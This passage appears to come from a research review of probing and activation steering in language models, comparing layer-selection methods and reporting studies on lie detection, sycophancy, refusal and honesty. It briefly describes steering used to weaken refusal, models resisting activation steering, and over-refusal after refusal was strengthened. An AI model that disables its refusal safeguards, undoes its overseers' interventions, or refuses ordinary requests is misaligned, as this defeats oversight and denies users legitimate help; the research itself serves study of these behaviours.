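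Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model does not ignore what the probe detects. The main problem is that $|w^\top d_i|$ leaves out how active a feature is. A feature with a weight of 2 and a typical strength of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the probe's score, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 4 adds 2. When Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account, 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe flipped 17.6% of answers, more than 16 shared features did. The features ranked highest for influence on the output flipped only 5.4%, so that ranking was no better a guide by itself.

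Removing the features also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect which word the model gives, but they may have nothing to do with a decision to lie.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Some readable signals may offer no useful way to intervene. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu calls these errors overthinking. A probe distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%.

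Liu tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but it made at least as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. The same code could steer refusal in a separate test. The probe's confidence on a question had no relation to whether steering helped (a correlation of −0.002).

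One possible explanation is the timing of the signal. At the end of the prompt, the probe was only 54.4% accurate, where chance was 50%. Its higher accuracy came from the last token of the response, after the model had already made its mistake. A direction that identifies an error at that point may not contain the information the model needed to avoid it.

The direction also overlaps with directions that matter for correct answers. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and breaking 104, so adjusting the activations can correct some errors. A probe that reads correctness from the activations also helped decide when to withhold an answer. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the model answered only the 60%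 of questions on which the probe was most confident.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related difficulty with models that agree too readily. Activations differ when a model gives in to a user and when it agrees because the user is right, but steering could not change one behavior without the other. This outcome was likely because the steering vector came from both kinds of agreement together. The paper limits its conclusion to the residual stream and notes that interventions on individual attention heads may be more selective.

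### The components that build the refusal direction

Steering works for refusal, but the layer where it works best is not where the model computes refusal. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) started from the most effective steering layer in each of four chat models and traced which earlier attention and MLP steps contribute to the effect there. Between 28% and 48% of those steps were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect.

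The paper calls this sparse, and many steps are indeed unnecessary, but the selected steps span nine to thirteen layers in each model. The best layer is probably where enough of their contributions have accumulated in the residual stream, rather than where any single step contributes. Attention steps supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while some MLP steps worked against refusal.

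Other sets of steps are also possible. The steps outside the selected set had almost no effect in two models, but they retained some influence in Qwen3-4B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that the latter two encode refusal more redundantly.

### When probes narrow the search

Defenders of probing can reply that a probe is useful if it reduces the number of layers at which researchers must generate and grade steered answers, even if it doesn't find the best layer for steering.

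The figures from Sadeghi and Becker partly support this. For truthfulness and sentiment in their three models, steering at the depth with the best probe gave between 68% and 94% of the largest effect at any of the ten depths. A depth picked at random would have given 33% to 64% on average. Always using the middle layer would have done almost as well as the probe on average (75% compared with 77%), but its worst result was 43%, compared with 68% for the probe.

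Keeping several candidate depths is safer than keeping only the one with the highest AUROC. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering depth had an AUROC within 0.02 of the highest. Keeping every depth within that margin would have left five to eight of the ten to test, so this rule mostly removes the early layers.

A layer's geometry better predicts the effect of steering when the measurement matches the intervention. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ranked layers by how well the classes separate along the steering direction. Testing the top three recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's gain on multiple-choice questions. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, had success with a readout that uses the model's own output matrix to show whether a concept is already in a form the output can use. Both measurements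 predict the effect of steering better than the accuracy of a freely trained probe does.

The evidence for searching near the probe's peak is weaker. Steering worked best seven layers before the peak in Qwen2.5-Omni and ten before it in Phi-4, but nine after it in MiniCPM. In Huan and colleagues' study of instructed lies, searching only the most readable layers would have missed most of the layers that produced the lie.

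## Choosing a steering layer from its geometry

To build a difference-in-means steering vector, researchers record a model's activations for pairs of examples, one with the behaviour they want and one without. If the geometry of those activations also showed which layer to steer, they would not have to generate and grade steered answers at every layer. This would avoid even more work when steering several layers at once, because a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers.

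Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *LayerNavigator* that steering at unsuitable layers can make a model's text less fluent and damage its other abilities. Their method and two later ones are designed to pick suitable layers using only the example pairs.

At a given layer, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the activations for the two examples in pair $i$. Their difference, $\delta_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$, is the pair's displacement. The steering vector $v$ is the average of the $N$ displacements.

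### Separability plus consistency

*LayerNavigator* gives each layer the score $D + C$, where

$$D = \frac{v^\top S_b\, v}{v^\top (S_b+S_w)\, v}, \qquad C = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \cos(\delta_i, v).$$

$S_b$ measures the scatter between the two classes and $S_w$ the scatter within them, so $D$ is the share of the variation along the steering vector that separates the classes. $D$ equals $J/(J+2)$, where $J$ is the Fisher ratio along $v$, so $D$ and $J$ rank layers identically. $C$ is 1 if all the displacements point the same way and near 0 if their directions have little in common. The method first standardises every coordinate so that a few large ones don't dominate.

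### Class averages with opposite signs

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a single direction for the whole model. They compute the difference in means at every layer and keep the one most similar, on average, to those from all the layers. With $\hat d$ for this direction and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the class averages at a layer, they steer that layer only if

$$(\mu_+\cdot\hat d)\,(\mu_-\cdot\hat d) < 0.$$

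In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are both near zero in the early layers. They take opposite signs in the middle layers, and the separation weakens towards the end.

This rule selects a set of layers but doesn't rank them. It also depends on where zero lies. A layer with class averages of −1 and 1 passes, while one with averages of 1 and 3 fails, even though the classes are equally far apart in both. This dependence on zero makes some sense for Dang and Ngo's intervention, which rotates activations around zero. There is no obvious reason to reject the second layer for ordinary steering, which adds a vector.

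### The length of a spanning tree

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, treat each displacement as a point and measure how widely the points spread. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points. The score is the total length of those links,

$$s = \sum_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{MST}} \lVert e\rVert,$$

and TopoSteer steers the layers with the longest trees. The name comes from topology: if one joins all points closer than some distance and gradually increases that distance, the link lengths are the distances at which separate clusters merge.

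Moving every point by the same amount leaves the tree unchanged, so the average displacement, which is the steering vector, does not directly affect the score. It affects the score indirectly because TopoSteer first standardises the activations. Widely separated classes increase each coordinate's standard deviation, and dividing by that larger standard deviation shrinks the tree. If the class averages are two within-class standard deviations apart in every coordinate, the tree is about 29% shorter than it would be with no separation.

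### Two layers in opposite orders

Suppose two layers each have four pairs of two-dimensional activations, with pair $i$ at $+\delta_i/2$ and $-\delta_i/2$. The average displacement $\delta_i$ is $(4, 0)$ in both layers.

| | Displacements | $D$ | $C$ | $D+C$ | Tree length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) | 0.970 | 0.985 | 1.955 | 4.2 |
| Layer B | (7, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) | 0.780 | 0.900 | 1.680 | 12.7 |

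The tree has three links in each layer, of length $\sqrt2$ in A and $\sqrt{18}$ in B. LayerNavigator would steer layer A, and TopoSteer would steer layer B. Standardising brings the tree lengths closer together, to 6.7 in A and 8.9 in B, but doesn't change either method's ranking.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the class averages stay fixed and only the spread grows. The theorem shows that the two criteria can disagree, but not that the layer with the longer tree is better. The example suggests that the layer with the shorter tree is better, because adding $(4, 0)$ at layer A is roughly right for every pair, whereas the pairs at layer B need anything from $(1, 0)$ to $(7, 0)$.

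### Results on persona questions

The case for TopoSteer therefore rests on experiments. Nguyen and colleagues steered five chat models towards six traits: conscientiousness, religious belief, self-awareness, self-improvement, building alliances and maximising impact. They used about 700 pairs per trait to compute the vectors and choose the layers, then tested on 100 other questions. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and the score is the average probability the model gives to the answer that fits the trait.

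All the methods added the same vectors at the same strength and differed only in the choice of layer. The random baseline chose only from layers in the middle third of the network, which makes it fairly strong. A second version of TopoSteer scales every displacement to length one before building the tree. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for steering one layer.

| Model | Unsteered | Separability ($D$) | Random | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
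|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

TopoSteer did best on Llama-8B, where choosing a layer by separability alone did slightly worse than choosing a random middle layer. On Qwen-3B, choosing by separability was worse than not steering. On Qwen-7B, the choice hardly mattered because no method gained even one point.

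Even on Llama-8B, some layers can work much better than the ones these rules choose. For the alliance trait, the random layer scored 89.4%, compared with 83.0% for TopoSteer and 81.7% for LayerNavigator.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered two and three layers at once. They report that the unit-length version beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, tied in one and lost in four. The standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven. Its average score over all 15 is 78.9%, compared with 78.8% for LayerNavigator, 77.5% for random layers, 77.1% for separability and 75.3% for the unsteered models. The unit-length version averages 81.5%, but nearly all of its lead comes from Qwen-3B.

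The poor result for separability conflicts with *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, which reports that $d'$, a measure of how well the classes separate along the steering direction, reliably identifies the best layer. If $d'$ is defined as usual, as the gap between the class averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, then $D = d'^2/(d'^2+4)$, so the two measures should rank layers identically on the same activations. The results may differ because of the tasks, the standardisation or the strength of steering.

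### Spread or depth

The success of the unit-length version is awkward for the theory behind TopoSteer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that other rules overlook how far the displacements extend, but scaling each displacement to length one throws most of that information away. What remains is mainly how much the directions differ. If the average of the scaled displacements points along $v$, the average squared distance between two of them is

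$$2\,(1-C^2).$$

A layer with low consistency $C$ therefore tends to have a long tree. Agreement between a layer's displacements makes LayerNavigator more likely to choose that layer and this version of TopoSteer less likely to.

Depth, rather than geometry, may explain the results. In Llama-8B, the displacements for conscientiousness form tight clumps at the first layer and spread out with depth. In Qwen-3B, the unit-length version selected the last of the 36 layers for all six traits, far beyond the middle band where emotion steering worked best. Always steering the last layer would have given the same score of 71.8% without any geometry.

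It is also unclear what steering at the last layer does. If the vector is added after that layer's computation, the model can no longer combine it with the question, so the vector shifts the preference for "yes" over "no" by nearly the same amount every time. Suppose a model gives the answer that fits the trait a probability of 90% when that answer is "yes" but only 40% when it is "no". A fixed push towards "no" can make both probabilities 71%, which raises the average from 65% to 71%. The model would be less biased towards "yes" without having any more of the trait.

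### Strength and number of layers

All these comparisons used a single steering strength, so a good layer could look bad because the push was too strong. For conscientiousness in Qwen-3B, LayerNavigator steered layers 21 to 23, and the score fell from 69.4% to 51.6%. The unit-length version of TopoSteer steered layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, since "yes" and "no" fit the trait equally often. The push at layers 21 to 23 may have been so strong that the question no longer affected the answer, in which case a weaker push there might have worked.

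The same steering strength is also larger relative to the activations at some depths than at others. *Selective Steering* reports that activations in Qwen2.5-7B grow rapidly in the early layers, level off and grow sharply again near the output. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how far an ordinary prompt that asks for a trait moves the activations, and finds larger shifts in later layers. A steering vector of fixed length would therefore be relatively strong in early layers and weak in late ones. The unscaled difference in means partly corrects for this, because its length also varies with depth. But a prompt also shifts activations by different amounts at different tokens, while a fixed vector added at every token shifts them all equally.

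Steering more layers does not reliably help. With one, two and three layers chosen by LayerNavigator, Llama-3B scored 73.8%, 81.4% and 75.1%. With layers chosen by separability, Qwen-3B fell from 61.1% to 59.6% to 56.4%. Each extra layer received a full-strength vector, so these changes could come from the number of layers, the greater total steering strength, or both.

Steering can make a model's text less fluent even when it improves the score. With three layers chosen by TopoSteer, Qwen-32B scored only one point above the unsteered model, while its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, rose from 3.7 to 7.9. In Llama-8B, perplexity hardly changed. Steering affected general knowledge less, with accuracy on the MMLU test falling by at most 3.1 points in any of the five models after steering for conscientiousness.

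### Pushes that fade

A push at one layer can also disappear before the output. This happened in *Stories in Space*, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The researchers steered a single layer along probe weights and used separate probes at later layers to track how the push faded. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the push lasted to the output.

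They conclude that later layers repair the change, which would resemble the drift into unpenalised layers during Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning. However, the added vector stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, so it may still be present but missed by later probes that read along different directions. Steering eight layers also adds more in total than steering one, so stronger steering at a single layer would be a useful control. With difference-in-means vectors, steering one layer was enough, so whether the effect fades depends on the vector's direction as well as the depth.

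*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models can undo steering more easily when it is applied at earlier layers. In Gemma-2-27B, the researchers saw more resistance at layer 22 (48% of the depth) than at layer 34 (74%). In Llama-3.3-70B, they got clearer examples of resistance at layer 33 than at layer 50. They suggest that steering early leaves more layers that can correct it. However, they picked these layers because the resistance was easiest to see there, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results.

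Steering at an early layer thus gives the model more opportunity both to act on the push and to counteract it. None of the three geometric rules shows which will happen, because all three use only activations from the unsteered model.

### Scores before and after steering

Adding a steering vector at one layer may make the scores for later layers out of date. A vector added at layer 20, for example, changes the input to every later layer, so the displacements there can change. It cannot affect the activations at layers 1 to 19, so the scores there stay the same.

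Nguyen and colleagues tested this by steering in rounds. They steered the highest-scoring layer, ran the 700 pairs through the steered model, recomputed the vectors and scores, and chose the next layer. This made TopoSteer worse in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than one point. The largest drop was from 80.5% to 78.1%, on Llama-3B with three layers. Steering in rounds improved LayerNavigator in six of ten comparisons, by up to 1.3 points.

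The original scores therefore still seem good enough for two or three layers at this strength. However, each round replaced the steering vectors as well as the scores, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. Keeping the original vectors and updating only the choice of layer would show whether the scores had become outdated.

Another option is to start steering and check early whether it is working. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* compares activations before and after steering over the first few tokens of an answer, using 1.4 million steered texts and 150 concepts. A classifier uses these differences to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. On new concepts, its F1 score averaged about 0.7 across the three outcomes. This method still requires running the steered model, but only for the start of each answer.

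### Different layers for different prompts

Picking one layer per trait means assuming that the same layer suits every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee instead train a predictor to choose a layer for each input (*Where to Steer*, 2026). Nelwan and Wicaksono extend the idea to several layers (*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, 2026).

Nguyen and colleagues compared this second method with TopoSteer on the persona questions. The second method steers every layer in turn on 200 labelled prompts per trait, then trains a small network to predict from a prompt's text which layers will work best. It scored 81.3% on average and took 15.9 minutes, while the standard version of TopoSteer scored 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. Testing layers directly therefore takes a modest amount of time, at least when the test is the probability of a single word. Grading long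 answers would take far more computation.

The gain may come from the method's access to labels and to steering results at every layer, rather than from adapting to each prompt. A fairer comparison would use the same trials to choose one fixed set of layers per trait. Rewording the test prompts would also be useful, since the best layer for the original wording may not be the best for another.

### Refusal and honesty

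Persona questions are a poor substitute for tests of refusal or deception. A model can answer "yes" to a question about conscientiousness without behaving conscientiously, and the score measures only that one-word answer. Refusal depends on whether the model goes on to help with a request, and deception on whether it has information that contradicts its answer. Dang and Ngo chose layers using harmful and harmless prompts, but they tested only weakening refusal. No published work appears to compare how well the three rules work for strengthening refusal, reducing over-refusal or making a model more honest.

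The closest work on strengthening refusal, *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), steers at every layer instead of choosing one. They compute a difference-in-means direction for each layer from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and keep the one that works best on a validation set. They then change the weights of every layer so that each adds a small push in that direction. The table shows the effect on four of the nine safety-trained models they tested.

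| Model | Harmful requests refused: before | After | Ordinary requests answered: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% | 92.7% | 99.2% | 95.9% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

A direction from one layer was thus useful across the whole network, even though concept directions gradually turn with depth. Pushing at every layer also made the smallest models refuse ordinary requests more often. The measured increase may understate the problem, because those requests came from Alpaca, which contains few of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions that models tend to refuse. The study does not compare pushing at every layer with pushing at a few, so it is unclear which layers produced the benefit.

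*CogSteer* (2025) uses a heuristic to select a layer and reports success in steering older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, away from toxic text.

Honesty may be a better test case for layer rules than the persona traits because steering can change it so much. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that an honesty vector raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%, and from 46.2% to 79.4% in a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned. Gains of around 30 points should make it much easier to tell a good layer rule from a bad one than it was in Qwen-7B, where all the rules scored within half a point of each other.
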